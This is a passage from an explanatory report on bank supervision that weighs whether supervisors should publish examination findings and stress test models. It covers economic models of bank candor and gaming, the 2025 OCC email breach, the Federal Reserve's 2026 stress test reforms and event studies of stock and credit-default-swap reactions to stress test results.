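The second premise applies mainly to weak banks. As Prescott and Slivinski point out, a bank that is doing well loses nothing when the supervisor publishes its results. A bank in trouble faces the market's reaction as well as the supervisor's, so it has the most reason to withhold information when the supervisor most needs it.

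To illustrate the third premise, suppose a bank gains 2 by hiding bad loans from its examiners and pays a penalty of 10 if they find out. A 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it, because 20 percent of 10 is 2. If the supervisor publishes its findings, and admitting the bad loans costs the bank another 3 in the market, then hiding them is worth 5 and deterring the bank takes a 50 percent chance of detection.

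The increase is that large only if the 10 covers everything a bank loses when examiners catch it lying. If the lie becomes public and the bank loses another 3 from the market's reaction, its total loss is 13, and a 38 percent chance of detection is enough to deter lying. Publication still makes lying more attractive, but by a smaller amount.

Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing findings makes it harder for supervisors to collect information, so they must either examine banks more closely or accept worse information.

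Another response is to raise the penalty. In the example, a penalty of 25 would bring the required chance of detection back to 20 percent. Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, two financial economists, recommend higher penalties in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), and they object that Prescott leaves out the benefits of market discipline. But harsher penalties can also discourage bank employees from reporting problems. According to ProMarket's *Fear of Punishment Distorts Bank Financial Reporting* (2022), employees who foresee the consequences rarely report a problem to management unless it is severe. Managers cannot tell examiners about problems that their staff have not reported to them.

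### Why voluntary disclosure would become compulsory

Prescott argues that letting each bank decide whether to publish its own rating would have the same effect as requiring publication, through the same unraveling that occurs in Goldstein and Leitner's model.

Suppose equal numbers of banks hold each of the five ratings. A bank rated 1 is worth 100 to investors, and each step down takes off 10, so a bank rated 5 is worth 60. When investors don't know the ratings, they value every bank at the average of 80. The banks rated 1 publish their ratings, and their value rises to 100. The average for the others falls to 75, so the banks rated 2, which are worth 90, publish too. That lowers the average to 70, and the banks rated 3 follow. The average is then 65, so the banks rated 4, which are worth 70, also publish. Investors then know that every bank that hasn't published is rated 5.

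The process works only if investors know that every bank has a rating and if no bank can forge one. It could also stop partway if publishing were expensive. These limits would matter little for CAMELS ratings, since every bank has one and could announce it at little expense. Protecting weak banks' candor is therefore a second reason, besides preserving risk sharing, to bar strong banks from disclosing their ratings.

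Leaving the ratings out would not solve this. Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, suggested that listed banks disclose important examination findings, along with management's explanations and plans to address them, after the agency had checked the text for accuracy. ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported that he wanted ratings to stay secret and that he admitted disclosure could destabilize a troubled bank. If such disclosure were voluntary, banks with no serious findings would readily say so, and investors would suspect that banks that said nothing had some.

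### When investors can see what the supervisor does

In Prescott's model, outsiders do not see what the supervisor does about a bad finding. Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, assumes that they do. After a stress test, for example, investors can see that a bank has had to raise capital or limit its dividend. Under Berlin's assumption, the case for confidentiality is less clear.

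Each bank in Berlin's model knows whether it is strong or weak. A strong bank manages its lending carefully even without extra capital. A weak bank does so only if its owners have enough of their own money at stake, so the supervisor wants it to raise capital, which is expensive. An examination reveals whether the bank is strong or weak with probability m and otherwise reveals nothing. If a weak bank lies and the examination exposes it, the worst the supervisor can do is make it raise the capital it needed anyway.

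If the supervisor keeps results confidential, a weak bank that claims to be strong escapes the capital requirement whenever the examination fails to detect its weakness. The supervisor can get the bank to admit its weakness only by offering it the same chance of escaping the requirement. If examinations succeed 80 percent of the time, the supervisor must let one in five weak banks that confess continue with too little capital, which regulators call forbearance. Creditors know this and charge more to banks that have not raised capital, since some of them are weak.

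If the supervisor publishes everything, no weak bank confesses. The supervisor then has to examine every bank, instead of only those that claim to be strong. When an examination reveals nothing, it makes the bank raise capital to be safe, even though the bank may be strong. Publication therefore replaces leniency toward weak banks with extra examinations and some wasted capital. Over the range in which the examination works fairly well, publication is the better policy if

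(1 − m) × (wF − E) > wc

Here w is the share of banks that are weak, F is the loss when a weak bank operates with too little capital, E is the cost of making a bank of unknown quality raise capital, and c is the cost of examining one bank.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of banks are weak and that for every $100 of lending, F is $20, E is $3 and c is $2. The expression in the second pair of parentheses is then 6 − 3 = 3, and the right-hand side is 0.6. If examinations succeed 70 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.9, so publication is better. If they succeed 90 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.3, so confidentiality is better.

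Berlin therefore favors publication when the supervisor's own model is relatively inaccurate. Goldstein and Sapra advise nearly the opposite, that supervisors publish only the figures they trust. In Berlin's analysis, an examination finds either the truth or nothing, never a wrong figure, so his result is a poor guide to publishing doubtful figures.

Berlin's result also depends on the punishment being mild. He notes that if supervisors could impose very large penalties, confidentiality would always be best, because weak banks would confess even without leniency. The same penalties should also make banks more honest when results are public, but he does not work out that case. He accepts that publishing results would be undesirable if supervisors' actions were secret too. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is therefore strongest for ordinary matters requiring attention, which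 outsiders never see.

### What supervisors can demand

Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so they do not have to rely on the bank's goodwill. Congress has also removed one reason for banks to resist. According to the law firm K&L Gates, most courts hold that a company that gives its lawyers' advice to the government can no longer keep that advice from anyone else. A federal statute makes an exception for material that banks give their supervisors, but it does not keep any finding secret.

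The power to demand records works best when examiners know what to ask for. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase stopped sending the OCC its investment bank's daily profit-and-loss report. The OCC's lead examiner at the bank told Senate investigators that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, thought it was "too much information", according to Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator, Investors* (2013). The bank also blamed a data breach. The OCC noticed the report was missing and asked the bank to resume sending it. But the investigators concluded that the bank had been able to avoid effective oversight of a large derivatives portfolio until losses and press reports exposed it, as quoted in American Banker's *Serious Shortfalls at JPM, OCC Over London Whale*. A bank spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that senior managers had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone.

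The OCC would have kept those daily figures confidential, so fear of official publication probably doesn't explain why the bank withheld them. Other banks' reports are not fully reliable under confidential supervision either. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a conference presentation, finds sizable revisions to the equity that failing banks originally reported, though some of these may correct honest mistakes. It also finds that bank closures almost never surprise supervisors, so examiners evidently learn about the trouble eventually.

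A supervisor cannot obtain records that a bank never made. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, study a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. Closer monitoring lets the regulator find the hidden models, but it also leads the bank to produce less information. Compulsory access can therefore recover some of the information a bank stops volunteering, but nobody has measured how much.

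### What bankers and examiners report

People who have worked in supervision often argue from experience that banks are more candid when findings stay confidential. In American Banker's *Stress Tests Touch Off Debate on Disclosure*, Richard Spillenkothen, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, said that examinations work best when bankers feel free to exchange information. He added that examiners at first kept the ratings secret even from the banks. His testimony deserves some weight, but banks and examiners also have other reasons to like secrecy, because it protects banks from embarrassment and examiners from second-guessing.

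Good relations between examiners and banks can weaken supervision. A confidential study that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009, and that later became public, found that examiners stationed at banks relied on good relationships to do their work and often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help. The study also found "excessive deference" to the banks, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. This deference resembles the forbearance in Berlin's model, though the examiners may simply have been timid.

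Surveys of bankers have mostly not asked whether they withhold information from supervisors. American Banker's *Going Beyond the Anecdote to Grade Bank Examiners* describes an anonymous survey that asked how long the examination lasted, whether the rating changed and how satisfied the bank was. Another survey asked whether examinations added value. According to American Banker's *ABA-Backed Report Proposes Improvements to Exam Process*, two respondents called examinations before the financial crisis counterproductive or too costly, while 23 said so of examinations after it. Ratings and examination reports were confidential in both periods, so bankers' opinions of examinations can worsen for reasons other than publication. Neither survey shows whether bankers withheld information from examiners.

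### The OCC email breach

In 2025, some large banks limited what they sent the OCC after its email system was hacked. Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity in the system on February 11, and the next day the OCC confirmed that an intruder was reading staff mailboxes through an account with administrator privileges. The intruder had had access since mid-2023. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* put the number of emails involved at more than 150,000. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the emails included supervisory information from banks.

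*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) cites unnamed sources in reporting that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically after the breach. S&P Global Market Intelligence, relying on media reports, also names Bank of America. The OCC said that examiners working inside the banks still had the access they needed.

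The episode supports the general idea that banks share less when sharing becomes riskier, even with a supervisor that can compel them. But these banks feared the theft of material that could help hackers break in, such as assessments of weak points in their computer networks. Even a financially healthy bank has reason to keep that from criminals. Fear of publication, by contrast, should affect weak banks most and make them reluctant to reveal bad loans by any route. Here, strong banks objected to electronic transfer, and examiners could still read the documents on site.

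Citigroup kept sharing information as before, according to Robertson and colleagues. The bank was under an OCC consent order at the time, so it may have felt less able to refuse. If so, a supervisor's legal power depends partly on how much a bank fears displeasing the supervisor.

The agencies' remedy also addressed theft. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (July 16, 2026) commits them to telling affected banks about a material compromise of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours. Banks may also flag highly sensitive documents, such as network diagrams, detailed results of simulated cyberattacks and plans for replacing executives. Examiners can then read these on the bank's premises or systems or accept a redacted version, but they can still take a copy if their superiors agree that supervision requires it.

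Under the statement, the promised 72 hours start only when the agency has reason to believe a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The FDIC (2026) press release says instead that they run from "discovery". In 2025 the OCC was still working through the stolen emails two months after it confirmed the breach, so under the statement's wording the 72 hours might not have started by then for many banks. The statement also gives banks no right they could enforce in court.

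Still, BPI, which represents large banks, welcomed the change because it lets banks keep their most sensitive data on their own systems. None of this affects whether supervisors should publish findings about loan losses, because they could do so and still guard network diagrams closely.

### How to measure candor

There is very little direct evidence on whether publication makes banks less candid. Mehran and Spatt say that little research exists on the costs and benefits of releasing more examination information, and that only the agencies' own staff can study the records. Schotland (1995) compared the secrecy of bank examinations with other agencies' inspection reports, some of which anyone can obtain. The comparison is useful but limited, because a bank with bad findings can face a run by its creditors, while a restaurant with a bad inspection report does not.

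A convincing study would need the agencies' cooperation. The agencies could select several hundred small banks and tell a randomly chosen half in advance that serious findings would be published after a year. For every problem in either group, examiners would record whether the bank raised it first. Researchers would later check the banks' internal audit reports and loan losses for problems that managers had known about but not reported. They would also have to weight problems by seriousness, since a bank facing publication might volunteer trivial problems and hide serious ones. If the banks facing publication volunteered a clearly smaller share of their serious problems, the third premise would have real support. Comparing what examiners eventually found in each group would test the fourth.

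Even that result might not hold for the largest banks, which have more uninsured creditors and are too few for a randomized test. A simpler first step would be to study the Federal Reserve's new policy of treating banks more leniently when they find their own weaknesses and promptly begin to fix them. If banks report more problems under this policy, it would be more plausible that they report fewer when doing so hurts them more. The 1989 law that made most formal enforcement orders public offers a historical comparison, though it is better evidence about how examiners behave than about what banks tell them.

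## Whether to publish the stress test models and scenarios

Investors learn how a bank did from its published stress test results. If the supervisor also publishes its models and the hypothetical recession before the test, banks can see how they will be judged and may change their behavior in response. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to seek public comment every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models.

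The main worry about publication is gaming, in which a bank improves its test result without reducing the risk that the test is meant to measure. Suppose the model assumes that every office loan loses 5 percent in a recession. A bank knows that loans on older buildings would lose 12 percent, but they pay more interest. If it also knows that the model doesn't account for a building's age, it can replace its other office loans with these. Its profits would rise and its projected losses would stay the same, but it would be riskier.

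### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

Leitner and Williams analyze this choice with a model in which a bank picks either a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator sees only a noisy signal of that value, which represents its stress test model's prediction. A bank with the safe asset always passes, while a bank with the risky asset passes only if the signal is above a threshold. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

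In their first example, the safe asset pays 1. The risky asset pays 2 in normal times and ω, a number between 0 and 1, in a crisis. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 20 percent, and a crisis costs society a further 3.5 if the bank holds the risky asset, perhaps because it defaults and brings down other firms. The expected gains from choosing the risky asset over the safe one are then:

Bank's gain = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2ω − 1 = 0.6 + 0.2ω

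Society's gain = 0.6 + 0.2ω − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.2ω − 0.1

The bank's gain is always positive, so it wants the risky asset whatever ω is. Society gains only if ω is above 0.5.

If the regulator reveals its signal before the bank chooses, the bank takes the risky asset whenever the signal is a passing one, even if it knows that the asset would be worth only 0.1 in a crisis. If the regulator keeps the signal secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing. It takes the risky asset only if

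chance of passing × bank's gain ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing

Banks with better assets are more likely to pass, so secrecy about the test makes each bank act on what it knows about its own assets. But secrecy can also deter a bank from making an investment that would benefit society.

To see both effects, suppose there are 100 banks with a risky asset worth 0.2 in a crisis, 100 with one worth 0.7 and 100 with one worth 0.9. The three groups would pass a standard test 30, 60 and 80 percent of the time, and an easier test 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time. Failing either test costs a bank 1.5.

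| Test | Signal | Banks that choose the risky asset | Society's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Revealed | Every bank with a passing signal | 7.0 |
| Standard | Secret | Those with assets worth 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Easier | Revealed | Every bank with a passing signal | 7.8 |
| Easier | Secret | Those with assets worth 0.7 or 0.9 | 10.8 |

Under the standard test, secrecy does slightly worse than disclosure because it deters the middle group from investing. A bank in that group would expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.74 − 0.4 × 1.5, or about −0.16, from the risky asset. The easier test raises that bank's chance of passing to 80 percent, so it invests. The banks with the worst assets still don't invest, because a 50 percent chance of failing is too high. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that, in their model, the best secret test beats the best fully public one if the regulator can set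 the threshold freely.

### When some disclosure is better

The regulator may do even better by revealing part of what it knows. Suppose a bank loses only 0.3 by failing the test. Under the easier test, even the banks with the worst assets now risk failing, and secrecy yields 7.8, no more than disclosure. The standard test would deter them and yield 8.8, but it would also reject more good investments.

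The regulator can reach 9.0 by keeping the easier test and telling a bank only when its signal is high enough to pass the standard one. A bank that hears nothing learns that its signal is lower than that. For a bank with an asset worth 0.2, hearing nothing lowers the chance of passing from 50 to 29 percent, which is enough to deter it from investing. But a bank that hears good news will invest however bad its asset is. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little harm to society.

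Partial disclosure works only if the regulator keeps to its disclosure rule. Silence makes banks more cautious, so the regulator would be tempted to stay silent even when the signal is high. Banks that expected this would learn nothing from silence.

Full disclosure can be better than secrecy when banks differ greatly and the regulator must use one threshold for all. Suppose half the banks in each group do not mind failing and the other half will invest only if they are sure to pass. Under a secret test, the first half risks failing and invests, while the second half does not invest. With the easier threshold, secrecy yields 3.9, half as much as disclosure.

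The Federal Reserve's situation is similar to this last case, because the Federal Reserve applies the same models and the same 4.5 percent minimum to very different banks. Banks also no longer simply pass or fail, because since 2020 a larger projected loss has meant a larger required capital buffer. The proof in favor of secrecy therefore does not settle what the Federal Reserve should do.

Leitner and Williams also show, in their model, that publishing the stress test models does not always call for a stricter test. If failing does banks little harm, a secret test has to be very strict to deter them, and the best public test may be less strict. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, was therefore only partly right to argue that publication would make materially higher capital requirements necessary to offset gaming.

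### From partial disclosure to public comment

For years the Federal Reserve described its models only in broad terms. In 2019 it adopted a policy of publishing certain equations and key variables, and showing how its models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that publishing even these sample portfolios could do harm. If banks can predict the results for the samples but not for their own unusual loans, many may copy the samples and end up exposed to the same losses.

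On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve said it would seek comment on all the models it uses to project losses and revenue. Trade associations, including the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League, still sued that month because they wanted to comment on the scenarios as well as the models. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), a joint motion to pause the lawsuit recorded the Federal Reserve's promise to disclose the models and set up a comment process.

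On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models' equations, variables and assumptions, with the reasons for them (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). The proposal would also require it to consult the public before using each year's scenarios or making material changes to the models. The board approved the proposal by 6 votes to 1 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests*, 2025).

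*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6 to 1. They differ little from the proposals. The first rule makes the annual consultations permanent and sets the models for the 2027 test. It also subjects banks with large trading operations to two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count the more damaging one.

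Starting in 2028, the second rule bases each bank's stress capital buffer on the average of its last two test results. The Federal Reserve estimates that the two rules together will reduce the yearly volatility of requirements by about 50 percent without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report.

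Averaging alone could account for much of that reduction. The averaged result changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. If results vary independently from year to year, these changes are typically half as large as they would be without averaging. But averaging delays the response to real changes. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 3 to 5 percentage points and stays there, the average is only 4 points in the first year.

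### Bowman's case for publication

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, first argues for disclosure on grounds of due process. A stress test result can limit what a bank pays its shareholders, yet banks could not see exactly how the Federal Reserve calculated the result or comment on the method beforehand. Bowman (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also objects that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Morgan Stanley had just won its appeal, but only after the Federal Reserve had published the mistaken result. Comments on a model could catch such a mistake before it affects anyone.

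She also objects to "unreasonable" volatility. If a bank's requirement changes sharply for reasons the bank cannot see, it has trouble planning its capital, and the requirement may not match its actual risks. The trade associations that sued, which have an interest in lower requirements, say this volatility has made credit scarcer and more expensive. Leitner and Williams cite Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), which did not examine stress tests but provides separate evidence that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less.

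Her third argument is that outsiders will find errors. Explaining the freeze on capital buffers, Bowman said in the Federal Reserve (2026) announcement that feedback would help the agency correct any deficiencies in its models. Comments have already led to two new provisions in the final framework, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

Bowman blames the board for acting only once a lawsuit had become inevitable. But she wants some stress testing to be private. In *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*, Schroeder (2026) reports that she also wants to use the tests to inform examiners privately about possible weaknesses, and to have examiners and banks discuss what the banks' own tests show. That would give supervisors some room to explore unusual risks without a public consultation, but the public would not see what they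 found.

### Barr's objections

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against both the proposal and the final rules. He had earlier compared full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He says they could also engage in "window dressing", making the balance sheet look safer for the test and then changing it back. He thinks new limits on how the Federal Reserve designs its scenarios will make both easier and leave supervisors less able to test for unusual risks.

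He expects the comments to be one-sided. Suppose the Federal Reserve has ten loan models. Five overstate losses by $2 billion each and five understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If banks point out only the overstatements and the Federal Reserve corrects them, the test will understate total losses by $10 billion, even though every correction was justified. Researchers and advocacy groups could point out the understatements, but they lack the detailed loan data that banks send to the Federal Reserve. Bowman's argument about error correction is therefore strongest if the Federal Reserve looks for understated losses itself.

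Barr's third concern is that slow public review will discourage the Federal Reserve from updating its models as banks develop new products. His example is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. He cites a 2015 paper by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, who found that the regulator left its model unchanged for as long as the stress test rule was in force. They also found that the regulator had assumed too mild a fall in house prices, a mistake that regulators can also make in a secret test.

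Barr (2026) criticizes the 2026 freeze in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the frozen buffers outdated and saying that the stagnation he predicted is already happening. But the freeze accompanied a change from one system to another, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the Federal Reserve will update its models once the annual process is running.

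He also fears a "model monoculture", in which banks rely on the Federal Reserve's models and spend less on their own. They might then all overlook the same risks and crowd into the same assets. Leitner and Williams find some support for this. In their model, if studying its own asset is costly, a bank will do so only if the regulator keeps its signal secret. But they note that secrecy may also lead a bank to waste money predicting the test instead of measuring its risks, an expense that publishing the models would save.

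Barr argues that the Federal Reserve should have asked whether to publish the models before publishing them, because it cannot take the details back until the models change materially. If disclosure proves harmful, the Federal Reserve could build new models and keep them secret, but that would take time and probably bring another lawsuit.

Some of Barr's dissent concerns changes to the models, which the Federal Reserve could have made without publishing anything. He calculates that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected its new revenue model to largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on the banking industry's estimates, which banks would have reason to make more optimistic.

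Barr's proposal to separate test results from capital requirements would also remove the legal argument for public comment on the models. The Bank Policy Institute called the proposal poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive. Like Barr, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants to use stress tests as a flexible supervisory tool instead of a way to set requirements, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

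### Evidence on gaming and predictability

The best-documented example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when the Federal Reserve disclosed much less about its models. Some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Barr says the hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep replacing expiring contracts at prohibitive prices, so the protection was not credible.

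The macro hedges show that banks will change their balance sheets to improve a test result, even when the models are secret. The banks needed to know only roughly what kind of recession the test would assume. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice themselves. Full disclosure would let banks game the test more precisely by targeting particular errors in the models, but nobody has measured how much difference this would make. Barr notes that the 2025 proposal accepts that gaming will increase but does not estimate the effect on capital.

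Banks could already predict fairly well how their projected losses would compare with those of other banks. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2016) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. The complaint about volatility could still be right, because the correlation doesn't measure how high the losses are. If every bank's projected losses rose by half from one year to the next, the correlation would be perfect, but their capital requirements could change a great deal.

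The 2026 test offers little evidence of how banks will respond to disclosure, because its results could not change their capital requirements. Banks had seen the models and proposed scenarios by October 2025. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Governor Lisa Cook acknowledged that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but thought the freeze on capital requirements reduced this risk for the year. From 2027 the results will affect requirements again, so banks will have more reason to game the test.

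Publishing the scenarios later could limit some of this. The 2025 proposal would have the test start from banks' balance sheets on September 30 instead of December 31. If the Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios after September 30, a bank cannot rearrange its balance sheet for that year's test. It could still shift its lending over several years toward loans that the published models treat too leniently. But outsiders can now look for such loans in the models too, and check quarterly reports to see which banks are making more of them.

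## How stock and bond prices reacted to stress test results

If stress test results contain information that is new to investors, the prices of bank shares and bank debt should move when supervisors publish the results. Economists have checked this for many American and European tests, mainly using event studies. They usually find that investors learned something, though it is often hard to tell what.

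### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share price did around an announcement with what it would probably have done anyway. Researchers use data from another period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The part of its price change that market-wide movements do not explain is the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

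Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. Suppose a bank has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, and the market falls 2 percent on the day after the bank's results come out. The bank's shares would normally fall 3 percent. If they fall only 1 percent, the abnormal return is −1 − (−3) = 2 percent, so investors apparently took the results as good news even though the shares fell. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react to it.

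Averaging abnormal returns across banks can hide the reaction to stress test results. If one bank's abnormal return is 4 percent and another's is −4 percent, the average is zero, as if investors had learned nothing. Averaging the absolute values gives 4 percent. Shares also move a little when there is no news, so researchers have to compare this figure with ordinary days. If these two banks' shares typically move by 1.5 percent over the same number of days, only about 2.5 percentage points are unusual.

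Prices react only to what investors did not expect, so the shares of a bank with a large capital shortfall can rise if investors had feared a larger one. A strong reaction is not evidence that publication did any good, because a sound bank's shares would probably also fall if a supervisor failed it by mistake.

### The 2009 results

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied 18 of the 19 groups in the 2009 test, leaving out GMAC because it had no publicly traded shares. They used data from July 2006 to June 2007, before the crisis, to estimate each bank's normal stock returns, and then measured abnormal returns over the three days around each of four events. The table gives the average abnormal returns in percent, first weighting banks equally and then by market value.

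| Event in 2009 | Banks later found short of capital (equal / weighted) | Banks with enough capital (equal / weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test, February 10 | −1.2 / 1.2 | −1.3 / −0.4 |
| Clarification of the program, February 23–25 | 24.6 / 16.8 | 1.9 / −0.1 |
| Paper on the method, April 24 | −3.9 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 0.5 |
| Results, May 7 | 12.8 / 10.1 | 3.1 / −2.2 |

The largest reaction came more than two months before the results. Over three days in February, the Treasury published the terms on which it would provide capital, and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress he saw no reason to nationalize banks. This news mattered mainly to banks likely to need capital. Their shares rose sharply while the others hardly moved, so investors must already have had a good idea of which banks were weak.

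In May, shares of the banks that supervisors found short of capital rose again, probably because investors had expected a larger shortfall. Analysts had forecast a total of $100 billion to $200 billion, and the published figure was $75 billion.

To test whether the size of each bank's shortfall was news to investors, Peristiani and colleagues used the bank's gain in February as a proxy for the shortfall investors had expected. Their theory was that the banks with the largest expected shortfalls had the most to gain from the government's reassurance. After this adjustment, an additional shortfall equal to 1 percent of a bank's assets lowered its return in May by about 1.1 percentage points. Regions was short by 1.76 percent of its assets and Citigroup by 0.30 percent, so the difference would lower Regions' return by about 1.6 points relative to Citigroup's. The researchers concluded that investors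 had worked out which banks were short of capital but not by how much. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino 2014), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

There is strong evidence that investors knew which banks were weak. The evidence about the size of the shortfalls is less certain because it comes from only 18 banks and depends on the February adjustment. Without that adjustment, the size of a bank's shortfall explains almost none of its return in May. Estimating β from a calm period may also affect the results. Weak banks' returns probably moved with the market much more in 2009 than in 2006, so the method could count some ordinary movement as abnormal.

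*Finding Comfort in Stress Tests* (Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro, 2015) used a different design, with a seven-day window, and instead found no significant average return for the tested banks in May 2009. But the average size of the reaction, ignoring its direction, was 11.8 percent for tested banks and 6.8 percent for untested ones. Both studies therefore found that the results moved prices a great deal.

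Researchers measure lenders' reactions with credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a company's default. The yearly price of this insurance, called the spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. In May 2009, spreads for banks with a shortfall fell by 0.59 percentage points relative to other banks' spreads. They had also fallen in February, by 0.29 to 0.45 points depending on the weighting. Peristiani and colleagues reason that lenders cared less than shareholders about the Treasury's terms for buying shares, but feared losses if the government nationalized a bank. They therefore attribute part of the February reaction to Bernanke's remarks.

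Prices thus moved most before there were any results, after an explanation of what the government would do with them. This fits the view that the success of the 2009 stress tests owed much to government support.

Publishing the method also affected stock prices. Around April 24, the 50 largest listed banks outside the test had abnormal returns of −5.4 percent, or −3.0 percent when weighted by market value. Investors may have used the supervisors' method to judge these banks themselves.

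### Later American tests

*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) covers nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published results. It compares 17 to 23 tested banks with 39 to 53 untested banks that had more than $10 billion in assets. It accounts for market movements, and also for company size because the tested banks were the largest in the country.

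Tested banks had an average abnormal return of only 0.87 percent over three days. Ignoring direction, the average was 2.75 percent, so good and bad news had largely canceled out. On seven of the nine dates, the tested banks' reactions were significantly larger than their usual movements. Their shares also traded more than normal. Reactions tended to be larger at banks that had more debt relative to their market value or had lost more in the financial crisis, as one would expect if investors were learning about banks' ability to survive a recession.

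Untested banks reacted almost as much, by 2.38 percent on average, so much of the news concerned the whole industry. It might also have concerned how the Federal Reserve would treat untested banks in the future. Flannery and colleagues checked this by looking at the larger untested banks, which were the most likely to be tested later, and found that they did not react significantly more than smaller ones. Untested banks whose shares normally moved with those of the tested banks did react more, which suggests that investors were learning about risks that the two groups shared.

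Failures seem to have been more informative than passes. Fernandes and colleagues drew their sample from the 100 largest American bank holding companies, starting with that full list. Ignoring direction, the average reaction was 7.1 percent for banks that failed and 3.3 percent for those that passed. With direction included, failing banks fell by an average of 0.5 percent and passing banks rose by 1.9 percent, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. These are preliminary figures from a conference presentation. The finished paper, *March Madness in Wall Street*, came out in 2020.

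In *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, Ahnert and colleagues (2020) also found that share prices reacted to passes and failures, and that on average the effect of the many passes outweighed that of the few failures. They caution against reading too much into this because so few banks failed. The same caution applies to the whole literature. The reaction to bad findings matters most for deciding whether to publish them, but there are few to study.

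Researchers disagree about how stress test results after 2009 affected banks' credit default swap spreads. Sahin, de Haan and Neretina (2020), in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, found that spreads consistently fell after results came out. Fernandes and colleagues found small increases on several dates, in a small sample. Flannery and colleagues found that spreads moved no more than usual, except in 2009. They suggest that investors thought the tests' hypothetical recessions were very unlikely.

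There is also some dispute about whether the tests became less informative. Sahin and colleagues found that reactions after 2009 were smaller and statistically weaker. Investors may have learned to predict the results, as Glasserman and Tangirala's work suggests. But banks were also healthier by then, so there was less bad news to reveal. Flannery and colleagues found that the reactions from 2013 to 2015 were still larger than zero and showed no clear decline.

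### The result and the capital decision

When a bank's shares fall after a stress test, investors may be worried about the bank's health, or they may expect smaller dividends. Most event studies cannot separate these two explanations, because the Federal Reserve used the test to decide how much banks could pay their shareholders.

*The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) separates investors' reaction to the test results from their reaction to banks' plans for paying shareholders and the Federal Reserve's decisions on those plans. From 2013 to 2019, the Fed published results in two stages about a week apart, using the same hypothetical recession for both. In the first stage, it assumed that each bank would keep its payments to shareholders at past levels, and it took no action on the results. In the second, it used the bank's new plans and could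 object to them. The Fed released the results after the stock market closed, so Guerrieri and Modugno could measure the overnight change in share prices, before much other news arrived.

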